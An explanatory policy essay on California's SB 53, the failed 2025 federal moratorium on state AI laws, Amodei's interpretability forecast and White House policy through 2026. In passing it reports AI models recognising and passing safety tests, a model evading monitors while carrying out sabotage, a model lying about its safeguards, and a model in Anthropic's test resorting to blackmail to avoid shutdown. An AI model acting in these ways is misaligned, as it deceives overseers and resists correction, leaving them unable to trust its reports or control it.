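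The staff's list of the release report's contents also no longer included the reasons for releasing a model or the limitations of the company's assessments. The staff described the changes to the disclosure duties as a simplification.

In September the staff also dropped the working group's warning that AI companies don't understand the technology well enough. They had used it in July to support the audits, so they no longer needed it. They kept the group's statement that companies "possess the most holistic information" about their models. But a legislator who read only the September analysis would have learned much more about companies hiding information than about the gaps in their knowledge.

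The main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.

| Subject | SB 1047, final version | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Write it before training, follow it and publish a redacted copy. | Write it, follow it and publish a redacted copy, with reasons for any material change. |
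| Report at release | Keep the results of risk assessments; the attorney general could demand unredacted records. | Publish a summary of risk assessments and their results. |
| Incidents | Report within 72 hours. | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. |
| Whistleblowers | Employees could report violations to the attorney general or the labour commissioner. | Employees who work on critical risks can report dangers and violations; contractors have no protection. |
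| Testing | Assess the model before release. | No prescribed tests; describe the company's own approach and follow it. |
| Dangerous models | Do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk. | No ban. |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026. | None; describe any use of outside evaluators. |

### What a company can disclose when it does not know

SB 53 works best when a company knows something alarming about its model, even if nobody understands the network. Suppose the company's biologists find that a new model can guide students through most of the steps of making a virus. The company must publish a summary of that assessment when it releases the model, and it may not make misleading statements about the danger. If managers hide the finding, an employee who works on such risks can report it to the attorney general.

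The law is less useful if the company hasn't tested for a danger. Outsiders can read its safety plan, notice that it contains nothing about viruses and complain, but the state cannot prescribe a test. The working group hoped that publicity would start a "race to the top", in which companies compete to look careful. This may happen, though customers would have to value caution and be able to judge which companies practise it.

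A company may also have used the best available methods and still be unable to explain why its model behaves well. It can then disclose only its uncertainty, which the law no longer expressly requires. The ban on misleading statements does not cover reasonable claims made in good faith. A company that sincerely calls its model safe after a careful test therefore breaks no law, even if the model passed because it recognised the test.

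The duty to report incidents has a similar weakness. Senator Scott Wiener's press release *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* promotes a "world-first" requirement to report dangerous deception by AI systems. In Wiener's example, a developer catches a system lying about how well its safeguards against bioweapons are working. If the lie materially increases the risk of a catastrophe, the developer has to tell the Office of Emergency Services. But the developer has to notice the lie first, so a model that hides its behaviour better will lead to fewer reports.

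OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, which sometimes evaded monitors while carrying out sabotage, show that this is a practical problem. The law would not have required OpenAI to report most of those results, because it exempts deception in tests designed to provoke it. The exemption is sensible, since companies might otherwise avoid running such tests, but it means the state learns about a model's ability to deceive mainly from what the company chooses to publish, or after something has gone wrong.

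Better interpretability tools would strengthen the case for a disclosure law such as SB 53 by giving companies more to report, provided that companies would not publish the findings anyway. For example, if engineers could detect that a model had recognised a test, regulators could reasonably ask for that to be included in the company's reports.

### How much evidence should come before a rule

In July the trade group Chamber of Progress objected that companies might face liability for what a model could enable "rather than what it has demonstrably done". On this view, legislators should wait until harm has happened. The working group had rejected such a narrow idea of evidence, and two groups of researchers criticised or refined it in 2025.

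Casper and colleagues, who had defended process regulation as a way of producing evidence, argued that demanding too much proof leads legislators to systematically neglect some risks. When nobody has to look for a danger, little evidence of it emerges, and that lack of evidence is then treated as a reason not to look. They listed 15 goals for rules that would help people find and study the risks.

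In July 2025, Bommasani and colleagues, including the working group's three leaders, published *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* in the journal Science. They wanted scientific understanding, not hype, to guide policy, and wanted policy to speed up the production of evidence. Casper and colleagues were more concerned about people who use the demand for evidence to delay rules. The two groups largely agreed on the first steps, since both favoured more disclosure and better conditions for outside research.

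Their agreement on disclosure leaves open how much evidence would justify stopping a release. The working group mentioned a helpful comparison, the Stern Review, a study of climate change for the British government. It put the cost of cutting emissions at about 1% of world output a year and the cost of inaction at 5% or more. In the simplest case, a rule that costs $c$ and fully prevents a loss of $L$ is worthwhile if the probability $p$ of that loss satisfies

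$$
p > \frac{c}{L}
$$

If the rule costs 1 and would prevent a loss of 5, it is worth having when the chance of the loss is above 20%. A government could therefore justify it even if it thought the loss would probably not happen.

Nobody has figures this good for AI, but the reasoning still helps. Publishing a safety plan that a company has already written costs little, so weak evidence of a serious danger is enough to justify requiring it. Keeping a model off the market may cost its developer billions, so legislators need either stronger evidence or a much larger possible harm to justify that. The argument for waiting is therefore very weak against the duties in SB 53. California responded to the evidence dilemma by starting with the rules that cost companies little. SB 53 gives the state no power to stop a model's release, even if the published evidence shows that the model is too dangerous.

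### Where the companies and trade groups stood

Anthropic supported the bill. In a letter reproduced in the committee's September analysis, it favoured disclosure duties over the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. It wrote that the bill would formalise what it and other leading companies already did. The law would therefore require little new of Anthropic while binding its rivals. Anthropic also argued that without a law, competition might push companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. It loosened its own scaling policy five months later, which suggests that the worry was reasonable. SB 53 lets a company weaken its plan but requires it to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

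Neither OpenAI nor Meta appears in the committee's September list of supporters and opponents. OpenAI had written to Newsom in August asking California to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the EU's Code of Practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. The September version of SB 53 let the Office of Emergency Services accept federal rules that are at least as strict as the state's. This resembles part of OpenAI's request, though the timing alone does not show that OpenAI caused it. After Newsom signed the bill, a Meta spokesman called it a positive step.

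The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it. They complained that it covered companies based on their size instead of their models' risk. They cited the working group, which had pointed to the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with an influential model. The objection was fair, but it was a reason to cover more companies, and the groups also wanted lighter penalties and 60 days to correct violations. In July, according to the committee's earlier analysis, the chamber and its allies had made a stronger point about security, comparing the publication of detailed cybersecurity practices to a bank putting the location of its cameras online. The law lets companies redact such details, and the September version requires fewer of them.

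The trade groups did not claim in their letters that researchers could now explain how the models work, and supporters did not rely on the opposite claim. In Senator Scott Wiener's press release, Stuart Russell complained that AI companies faced fewer legal requirements than sandwich shops, but he did not mention opacity. The law he was endorsing was weaker than SB 1047.

### The law in operation, and the return of audits

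SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Anthropic had published a compliance framework the month before. In February, Fortune reported the first prominent accusation of a violation. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported the bill, said OpenAI had released a coding model without safeguards that the company's own framework promised. OpenAI said it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also act on their own for long periods.

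This dispute shows how much depends on the company's own wording, because the law sets no other standard for the safeguards. The audits in the July draft would not have begun until 2030, so they could not have helped here. In a later dispute of this kind, an auditor who had to point out passages too unclear to check might have exposed the ambiguity, but finding out how autonomous the model was would still have required testing it.

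The state's own reports will add little for now. The Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general do not have to deliver their first summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports until 1 January 2027, and the summaries will be anonymized. The Department of Technology has until the same date to recommend changes to the definitions that determine which companies the law covers.

Legislators have returned to outside auditing. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* noted in 2025 that Illinois was considering yearly third-party audits, and Illinois has taken up the subject again in SB 315. California's AB 1405, in its 2025 form, would have created a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. A register can help companies find auditors and make it harder for dishonest ones to stay in business, but it cannot provide the standards that are still missing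 for judging whether a model is safe.

SB 813 is more ambitious. An early version from 2025 would have had the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models some protection from lawsuits. Certifiers could examine a model's behaviour as well as the company's paperwork, so they might find dangers the developer had missed. The legal protection is harder to defend, because a company would earn it by passing an assessment, which is weak evidence that an opaque model is safe. If the certifier was wrong, people the model harmed would bear more of the loss.

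## The 2025 proposal to stop states enforcing AI laws

While California's legislators were working on SB 53, Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year moratorium on states enforcing such laws. The House passed it in May 2025, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Both sides argued mostly about conflicting state laws, competition with China and the safety of children. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the most thorough argument about whether anyone understands AI models. He expected researchers to be able to diagnose models' faults within ten years, but he still opposed the moratorium.

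### What states could no longer have enforced

In mid-May, the House Energy and Commerce Committee put the moratorium into a large tax and spending bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. According to Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market*, the moratorium would have kept states, cities and counties from enforcing any regulation that specifically targeted AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems.

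States could still have enforced laws that made AI easier to deploy, and general laws that treated AI like any other product. If a company defrauded a customer through a chatbot, for example, a state could have sued the company under ordinary fraud law. But states could not have enforced special requirements for an AI system's design, performance or documentation, so the moratorium would have blocked testing and disclosure mandates, including the main duties in SB 53.

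The moratorium's scope did not depend on whether anyone could understand a system. The bill defined automated decision systems to include programs that use ordinary statistics to produce a score or a recommendation, so the moratorium could have covered a bank's readable scoring table as well as a language model.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had led the House's task force on AI, said the committee had used a budget bill because it wanted to spend $500 million on bringing AI into the federal government and feared that state laws would interfere. State legislatures had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in five months, he said. He added that nobody really wanted the moratorium to last ten years, and that its length was meant to get everyone to negotiate.

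The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for it but later said that she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted no. A no vote from her would have defeated the bill. She objected that the moratorium violated states' rights and that nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years. Her second objection resembles Scott Wiener's reason for requiring tests in SB 1047.

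### One "black box" and more than 25 patchworks

The day before the House voted, an Energy and Commerce subcommittee held a hearing on AI regulation. In Hendrix's transcript, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of large technology companies, says "black box" once and "inscrutable" twice, and no one else uses either term. The word "interpretability" does not occur. Speakers used "explain" only in its everyday sense, such as asking a witness to explain a point. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute said that two-thirds of European businesses do not understand their obligations under the EU AI Act, a claim about understanding the law rather than AI models. "Patchwork", the usual word for conflicting state laws, occurs more than 25 times.

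| Subject | Who raised it | What they concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting state laws | Three of the four witnesses and at least six Republicans; one Democrat agreed that a patchwork is bad | Congress should set national rules, and most of these speakers wanted to stop the states first. |
| China | At least ten speakers | Mostly that rules must not slow American companies down. |
| Children's safety | Kak and at least four Democrats; one Republican asked about it | States must remain free to act; Thierer replied that general laws would still protect children. |
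| The states' role | Several Democrats | States have to act because Congress has not. |
| Systems that people cannot understand | Kak | The law should require disclosure. |

The Democrats defended state AI laws on practical grounds, and hardly anyone argued that the Constitution entitles states to make them. Kak, Kathy Castor and Darren Soto spoke about Sewell Seltzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who killed himself after becoming attached to a chatbot. Castor said that 40 state attorneys general had written to Congress to defend state laws on matters such as AI-generated explicit images, deceptive election videos and software that sets rents.

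Kak mentioned black boxes when Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat, asked her what strong transparency rules would look like. She said the AI industry gets its power from "structural forms of obscurity". She wanted developers to say what data they had used, and to give small businesses that build on their models enough information to find out why something went wrong. These are good remedies for developer secrecy, and her examples mostly fit that problem. One was a program that cut the home care of 4,000 disabled people in Arkansas. The program followed fixed rules, and a lawsuit revealed that it applied some of them wrongly. The people who lost care could not have known this, but anyone with access to the program could have found out without any advance in interpretability.

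Disclosure also had some support from the other side. Marc Bhargava of General Catalyst, an investment firm with stakes in Anthropic and Mistral, preferred national rules to state ones. His firm examines how a start-up collects its data and trains its models, tests the models' outputs, and asks the founders to write down what harm their product might do. He thought the law could require short standard reports on models, as long as companies helped design the reports. Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce was more worried about disclosure, and said the EU's rules might give competitors, including Chinese ones, valuable information and help people misuse powerful systems.

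Thierer made a version of the argument for waiting when he called the moratorium a "learning period" in which people could "figure out what works". He compared it to a 1998 law that had temporarily banned certain taxes on the internet. Bhargava added that models change every three to six months, so detailed rules soon go out of date. Both arguments concern missing knowledge about rules and their effects, and better interpretability tools would supply little of it. The moratorium might even have slowed the learning, because if no state can enforce an audit requirement, nobody finds out what the audits cost or which faults they catch.

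The two sides disagreed most about whether Congress would act. Obernolte argued that states with their own privacy laws had obstructed a national one, and he wanted to avoid the same trouble with AI. Castor had complained earlier in the hearing that the committee was putting "the cart before the horse" by blocking state laws before it had anything to replace them with. A rough calculation shows why this mattered over ten years. If Congress had a 10% chance of passing a national AI law in any given year, the chance that it would still have passed nothing when the moratorium ended would be

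$$
0.9^{10} \approx 35\%
$$

The 10% is only an illustration, but Congress's long failure to pass a privacy law suggests that it is not an absurdly low figure.

### Amodei's forecast

In April 2025, a month before the hearing, Amodei wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that people's lack of understanding of AI models was "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". He compared training a model to growing a plant, where people choose the soil and the light but not the exact shape of the branches.

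He traced several dangers to this. Developers can neither predict nor rule out that a model will try to deceive people. They can test for deception by talking to the model, but he compared this to asking somebody whether he is a terrorist. Developers also discover jailbreaks only by trying them, but they might be able to block them all if they could see inside the model.

Amodei also argued that opacity makes the dangers hard to prove. Nobody can observe a model thinking deceitfully, so people must rely on theoretical arguments, which some find compelling and others laughable. He sympathised with both reactions. His point weakens the demand for more evidence before regulation, since the inability to look inside models may be why the evidence is missing. But it does not show that the danger is real, because there would be just as little evidence if the models were harmless.

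Amodei was optimistic about the research, though he thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts, so the features Anthropic had found in Claude 3 Sonnet might be only about 3% of the total. Researchers could now trace some of a model's steps. When someone asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, "Dallas" activates "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together activate "Austin". In another experiment, one team planted a hidden fault in a model and other teams looked for it. Several found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. The result was encouraging, but the teams knew that the model had a fault, whereas the developer of a new model doesn't know whether there is one to find.

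He hoped researchers would eventually be able to give a model something like a brain scan, which would reveal weaknesses in its safeguards and tendencies to lie or seek power. He said he would "bet strongly" on a reliable version within five to ten years. But he thought AI as capable as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive much sooner.

| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses" | As soon as 2026 or 2027 |
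| Anthropic's goal of reliably detecting most problems in models through interpretability | 2027 |
| A reliable brain scan for very advanced models | 2030 to 2035 |
| End of the proposed moratorium | 2035 |

Amodei considered it "basically unacceptable" for people to be totally ignorant of how such powerful systems work. But he did not yet want the law to require companies to examine their models' inner workings, because it was not clear what such a law should tell companies to do. He wanted governments to make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He also wanted the United States to restrict sales of advanced chips to China. He thought that if democracies had a lead of a year or two, they could use part of it to improve interpretability before they built the most powerful systems.

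### Does the forecast support waiting, disclosure or testing?

The forecast gives legislators a good reason to wait before they make brain scans compulsory. A law passed in 2025 would probably have required the wrong method, perhaps sparse autoencoders, which Google DeepMind's researchers had found disappointing a month before the essay. But the forecast gives legislators no reason to delay other rules, because by Amodei's dates powerful models may well arrive before the scans do. If the models arrive in 2027 and the scans in 2032, people will have to manage without the scans for five years.

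The moratorium was also poorly suited to waiting for better science. If a reliable scan had become available in 2030, a state could have written a clear law requiring developers to use it, but could not have enforced that law until 2035. If the research had failed, states would have needed other protections, and they could not have enforced those either. Someone who wants to postpone rules until the science improves should want legislators to be free to act when it does. Congress would have kept that freedom, so the case for the moratorium again depended on trusting Congress to use it.

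Disclosure, which Amodei recommended, is most useful when companies are already looking inside their models. If one developer reports that it found signs of deception and another reports that it never looked, customers and regulators can see who was more careful. Amodei hoped this would start a "race to the top". But a company with no interpretability researchers could obey a disclosure law by saying it has none, without making its models any safer.

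His essay supports a duty to test more strongly than he acknowledges. If powerful models arrive before the brain scan, people will have to rely largely on testing what the models do. These tests are poor at catching a deceitful model, as his comparison with the terrorist suggests, but they work better for other dangers, such as help with making a virus. Anthropic argued in 2024 that a law should not prescribe particular precautions while the science was changing. Legislators can partly meet that objection by requiring state-of-the-art tests without listing them, as the EU did.

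The weakest part of Amodei's plan is that it seems to need a pause. A lead over China gives interpretability researchers more time to catch up only if American companies hold back. In a footnote, Amodei doubted that companies would slow down even within democratic countries, and compared fighting the market to stopping a freight train with a toe. A disclosure law would not make them slow down. Amodei thought that truly compelling evidence of danger might just make a slowdown possible, and that interpretability was the most likely source of such evidence.

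Nobody at the hearing in May used Amodei's forecast to argue that the black-box problem would soon be solved and special rules would be unnecessary. The critics whom Reason interviewed or quoted in June did not mention it, and Thierer did not cite the essay in his written testimony that September. Opponents of state laws could have quoted the forecast selectively, but that would have been awkward because Amodei had combined it with a warning that the models might become extremely powerful before the problem was solved.

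### "Too blunt"

Amodei argued against the moratorium in a New York Times article on 5 June. He asked the White House and Congress to agree on a national transparency standard instead, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* (2025). He argued that AI could fundamentally change the world within two years, and that "in 10 years, all bets are off" (Fortune, 2025).

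Amodei supported this with examples of what models had done in tests. He cited Anthropic's blackmail test, in which a chatbot tried to avoid being shut down, and reports that a version of Google's Gemini was getting close to being able to help people carry out cyberattacks. Testers had learned both by observing the models' behaviour, so readers could follow his case without knowing anything about interpretability. If Congress would not act, he wanted state laws to fill the gap without being "overly prescriptive or burdensome".

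Reason, a libertarian magazine, replied that the head of an established company had a commercial interest in rules that would burden his rivals. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told the magazine that the blackmail test was "very contrived", since people can simply switch an AI system off. He was right that the test gives little idea of how often a model would resort to blackmail in ordinary use, but a contrived test can still reveal something a model can do. An operator who trusts the model may also not know there is a reason to switch it off.

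Mittelsteadt favoured a national transparency law but thought that 50 state versions might "actually make models less legible". Reason does not explain how. Companies might have to describe the same model in many formats. That would be tiresome for readers, but it would not hide anything a single report would reveal.

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which also favours light regulation, described the choice as between a national law that required only transparency and "intrusive state regimes" with audits and even criminal penalties. He described some state bills fairly, but Congress was not considering such a national law. The moratorium would have blocked the state laws without replacing them. Amodei made this point in an October statement on Anthropic's website, writing that he had always wanted a uniform federal standard, but that AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress, so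 Anthropic had supported SB 53.

In the same statement, Amodei also used the lack of understanding to respond to accusations that Anthropic had made politically biased models. Part of his reply was that models learn from their training data "in ways that are not yet well-understood" and that developers never fully control the models' output. That was true, but a developer could say the same about almost any fault. His better answer was to cite outside studies that had compared the bias of different companies' models, because such comparisons do not require anyone to understand the cause of the bias.

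### Why senators abandoned the moratorium

Republicans were using a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by a simple majority, but the Byrd Rule limits such a bill to budgetary provisions. Senate Republicans therefore turned the ban into a condition for receiving money from a $42 billion federal broadband programme. A state that wanted to connect its rural homes might thus have had to stop enforcing its AI laws. Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, told a House subcommittee on 4 June that states were at "the 1-yard line" and ready to start building (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *AI in the Everyday*, 2025). The senators later limited the condition to $500 million of new money.

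Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, changed sides twice in the final days. She had objected to the moratorium, partly because her state protects musicians against AI imitations of their voices. On 29 June she agreed on a compromise with Ted Cruz of Texas, who had led the effort in the Senate. The moratorium would have lasted five years and exempted laws on children's safety and on the use of people's voices and likenesses, provided that these laws did not burden AI companies too heavily. She withdrew her support the next day, saying that the wording could still let large technology companies exploit children, creative artists and conservatives, and that Congress should pass its own protections before it blocked the states'. She then joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in proposing to remove the moratorium.

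Neither of Blackburn's reasons was a claim about how models work. When a program copies an artist's voice, the artist suffers the same loss whether or not engineers can explain the program. Cruz blamed outside interests for the collapse of the compromise and also voted to remove the moratorium. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep it.

The margin of 99 to 1 exaggerates the opposition. Once Blackburn withdrew her support, the moratorium's supporters expected to lose and had little to gain from voting for it on the record. Some in their own party also opposed it, including 17 Republican governors who had written to the leaders of Congress that week. The governors wanted to keep the power to protect their citizens, and their argument did not depend on the science of neural networks.

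### Thierer and the states in September

Supporters of national rules soon tried again. On 18 September, a House Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing titled "AI at a Crossroads: A Nationwide Strategy or Californication?" Thierer (2025), in *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer*, asked Congress either to revive the moratorium or to use more targeted preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. He did not claim that researchers understood the models or soon would. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier, who had published with Thierer on preemption, began his written statement with references to the AI race with China, citing works such as "How the US Could Lose the AI Arms Race to China".

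Thierer's main concern was that one or two large states would set the rules for the whole country. California was considering almost 50 AI bills and New York more than 130. A company that offers the same model everywhere may have to build it to suit the strictest state. He quoted three Democratic governors who shared his worry about conflicting laws, including Jared Polis of Colorado, who had called for preemption of the AI law he had signed.

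State officials had told Congress the opposite. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's record of its 4 June hearing lists letters and statements from the National Association of Attorneys General, the National Conference of State Legislatures and the Council of State Governments. At the hearing, Matsui called the states "laboratories of democracy", whose experience could help Congress write better rules. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, joined state legislators in an open letter against federal limits on state AI laws.

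Thierer answered that an experiment is no longer local if every company in the country has to take part. He was right about laws that change a model's design, because a developer can hardly train a separate model for each state. His point is weaker against disclosure laws such as SB 53. A company that has published its safety plan for California needs to do little more to publish it for New York, and a national law could set one format later.

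Thierer came closest to the subject of understanding when he wrote that state officials lack the technical expertise and classified intelligence that may be needed to judge the safety of frontier models. This is plausible for weapons, since federal scientists know things about pathogens and nuclear materials that state regulators do not. If only the federal government can judge these models, that is an argument for federal tests. Thierer did want a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to oversee their safety, and he suggested that Congress could give it more money and authority. At the time, CAISI could test a company's model only if the company agreed, so if Congress had overridden state laws without giving CAISI the power to require tests, nobody in the United States would have had that power.

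Thierer also accepted that Congress might add "light-touch" national rules, including transparency requirements, which is roughly what Amodei had asked for in June. They disagreed about what should happen until Congress acted. President Trump called for a single federal standard in July, when he presented his AI Action Plan. Congress had not passed one by December, when he issued an executive order against state AI laws.

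## White House policy on opaque models and state laws, 2025 and 2026

In July 2025, five months before President Trump signed his order against state AI laws, his officials wrote that frontier models were hard to understand. In the same document, they proposed research into the problem and limits on federal money for states with burdensome AI rules. The two proposals are consistent if the federal government intends to oversee AI itself. If it doesn't, the officials were asking states not to regulate AI while nobody had a duty to check models that the officials thought were poorly understood.

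### What the officials wrote about frontier models

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025, with an introduction signed by three of Trump's advisers, including Michael Kratsios, who ran his science office. The officials conceded at the start of the section on interpretability that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood". They explained that engineers know in general how language models work but often cannot say why a model produced a specific output. This account of model opacity is accurate, and it is clearer than most official documents from these debates.

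White House officials were mainly worried that opacity would stop people from using AI, whereas the European Commission had argued in 2021 that it makes laws hard to enforce. If nobody can explain a model's outputs, its behaviour is hard to predict, and that makes it "challenging to use advanced AI in defense" and in other work where lives are at stake. For example, an army might test a model on 10,000 old drone photographs and find that it recognises tanks 98% of the time. If none of the photographs shows snow, a commander in a snowy country doesn't know whether to rely on the model.

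The officials proposed that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, lead a programme on interpreting AI systems, controlling them and making them resistant to attacks. They also proposed a hackathon where academics would test AI systems. They set no budget or deadline for either proposal.

The officials also favoured testing. They wanted federal agencies to develop better evaluations, and regulators to "explore" using them, over time, when applying existing law. CAISI, the federal AI standards body, would evaluate frontier models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, a commentary for a legal research institute, welcomed this proposal in particular. But CAISI would work "in partnership with frontier AI developers", and the officials did not propose requiring developers to take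 part. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policies, classifies the plan as applying mainly to the government, not to companies.

The officials were stricter about synthetic DNA, which somebody could use to make a dangerous virus. They wanted the government to require federally funded research institutions to buy it only from suppliers that screen orders and customers, and to enforce this "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". They did not explain why voluntary cooperation would be enough for a model that might help somebody design the virus.

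Readers of the White House's plan disagreed about how seriously officials took interpretability. ARI treated the research proposals as central to the plan and praised them. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, in its *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), listed interpretability among the "high-stakes gaps" that the White House's plan overlooks. The plan did propose interpretability research, so this criticism is wrong if it means that officials ignored the subject. It is more reasonable if it means that research proposals are not enough, since AEI thought these gaps might need more federal involvement.

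### "Prudent" and "burdensome" state laws

The officials also wrote that AI is "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage", whether federal or state. They wanted agencies to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when awarding AI-related funds, and to limit them if the state's rules might make them less effective. But they added that the federal government should not interfere with states' right to pass "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation".

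America's AI Action Plan did not define "prudent" or "burdensome", so a governor considering an audit law could not tell which term would apply to it. The plan also did not connect its passage on states with the one on interpretability six pages later, though a state law requiring companies to test their models and publish the results would have produced some of the evidence that federal researchers needed. ARI warned that the funding limits could alienate Republicans who value state autonomy.

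### The order of December 2025

Trump acted on the threat on 11 December 2025 by issuing an order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order gives three reasons for opposing state laws: fifty sets of rules are hard to comply with, particularly for start-ups; some states make companies build "ideological bias" into their models; and some state laws regulate business beyond the state's borders.

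The reasons given do not include model opacity or the argument that testing is premature. The order does not contain the words "interpretability", "black box" or "testing". It mentions safety only in connection with children, and it calls for an evaluation of state laws, not of models.

| Who must act | What they must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney General | Set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. | 30 days |
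| Secretary of Commerce | Publish a list of "onerous" state laws, including any that make models alter "truthful outputs" or that compel disclosure in ways the Constitution forbids. | 90 days |
| Secretary of Commerce | Make states with such laws ineligible for part of the federal broadband money. | 90 days |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides laws that alter "truthful outputs". | 90 days |
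| Federal Communications Commission | Begin considering a federal disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws. | 90 days after the list |
| White House advisers | Draft a national law that overrides conflicting state laws, but not lawful ones on child safety, most data-centre matters or the state's own use of AI. | None |

The broadband condition resembled the one the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove in July. Trump also told agencies to consider attaching conditions to other grants. A state that already had a law the White House opposed might have to promise not to enforce it while receiving the money.

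The order directs officials to look for state disclosure laws that violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech, but it also opens the way to a federal disclosure standard. These aims are difficult to combine because the First Amendment limits the federal government too. If California may not force a company to publish its opinion of a model's risks, neither may the federal government. The free-speech objection is therefore a reason to limit what any government demands, and does not favour federal rules over state ones.

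### When is an output truthful?

Trump's main example of a harmful state law was Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", which he said might force models to produce "false results". That could happen, but it is often hard to know whether it has.

Suppose a bank's model estimates that 20% of applicants from one ethnic group will default on a loan, and 10% from another. If both groups actually default at a rate of 10%, a law that makes the bank correct the model makes its outputs more truthful, but if the estimates are right, a law that forces them to match makes the outputs less truthful.

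The bank can compare the estimates with whether its borrowers later repaid, but it has no repayment records for the people it refused. If the model is a large neural network, the bank's engineers may also be unable to tell whether it relies on applicants' finances or on a proxy for their ethnicity. Officials who want to protect truthful outputs therefore first need to find out which outputs are truthful. For an opaque model, that takes careful testing, which the order does not require.

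### The objections

On 26 November 2025, after reports of a draft order but before Trump signed it, Doris Matsui and about 80 other House Democrats wrote to the leaders of both chambers of Congress to object. They argued that the Senate had already rejected the idea, that the draft would use federal money to coerce states into abandoning laws they had properly passed, and that Congress had put nothing in those laws' place. They cited harms that had already occurred, including deepfakes, scams and suicides that chatbots had reportedly encouraged. They praised SB 53 as a common-sense law but did not argue that states had to act because nobody understands the models.

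Alan Butler, who directs the privacy group EPIC, argues that a president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order directs officials to sue, withhold money and ask Congress for a law, but does not directly claim the power to eliminate state laws. Lawsuits and withheld money can put pressure on a state even if the government would eventually lose in court.

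Kratsios defended the policy on 14 January 2026 at a House Science Committee (2026) hearing on carrying out the Action Plan. According to WCBM's *White House continues its push to advance AI action plan*, he said that conflicting state laws favour "deep-pocketed" companies, because small ones cannot afford to comply with 50 sets of rules. This is a fair point about laws that apply to every business that uses AI, but a poor argument against SB 53, whose main duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million.

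Zoe Lofgren answered that Congress should not override the states "while here in Congress, we do nothing". In 2024 she had asked California to put SB 1047 aside, but by 2026 she was more worried that Congress would stop the states and then fail to act.

### Utah, Colorado and the courts

The White House soon opposed a state bill that it did not consider prudent, proposed by Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah. Much like California's SB 53, the bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It would also have required them to publish child-protection plans for some chatbots. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate on 12 February that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. A Utah House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but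 the Senate did not pass it.

This is strong evidence of how the White House applied its policy. The bill did not ban any model and, apart from its provisions on children, required little of the largest companies that California did not already require. If the White House could not accept even this bill, it is hard to think of a state law on frontier model safety that it would have called prudent.

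Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law, but the state replaced it before any court decided whether it had to. Governor Jared Polis signed the new law, which relies mainly on notices to the public, on 14 May 2026. EPIC said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may have sped up the change, but Polis had wanted a federal law to override the original act well before the Justice Department sued.

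On 1 July, almost four months after Trump's deadline, the FTC voted to seek comments on a proposed statement that federal law "impliedly" overrides a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to override state law. By the end of November, no court had ruled on the argument.

In a different challenge to a state law, xAI argued that Minnesota's ban on software that creates realistic nude images of people from ordinary photographs violated free speech. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that on 4 September a federal judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* adds that he found the balance of interests heavily favoured the state. xAI appealed. The ruling shows that a state can enforce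 a rule about what software does without explaining how the software works, but it does not address Trump's theory of preemption.

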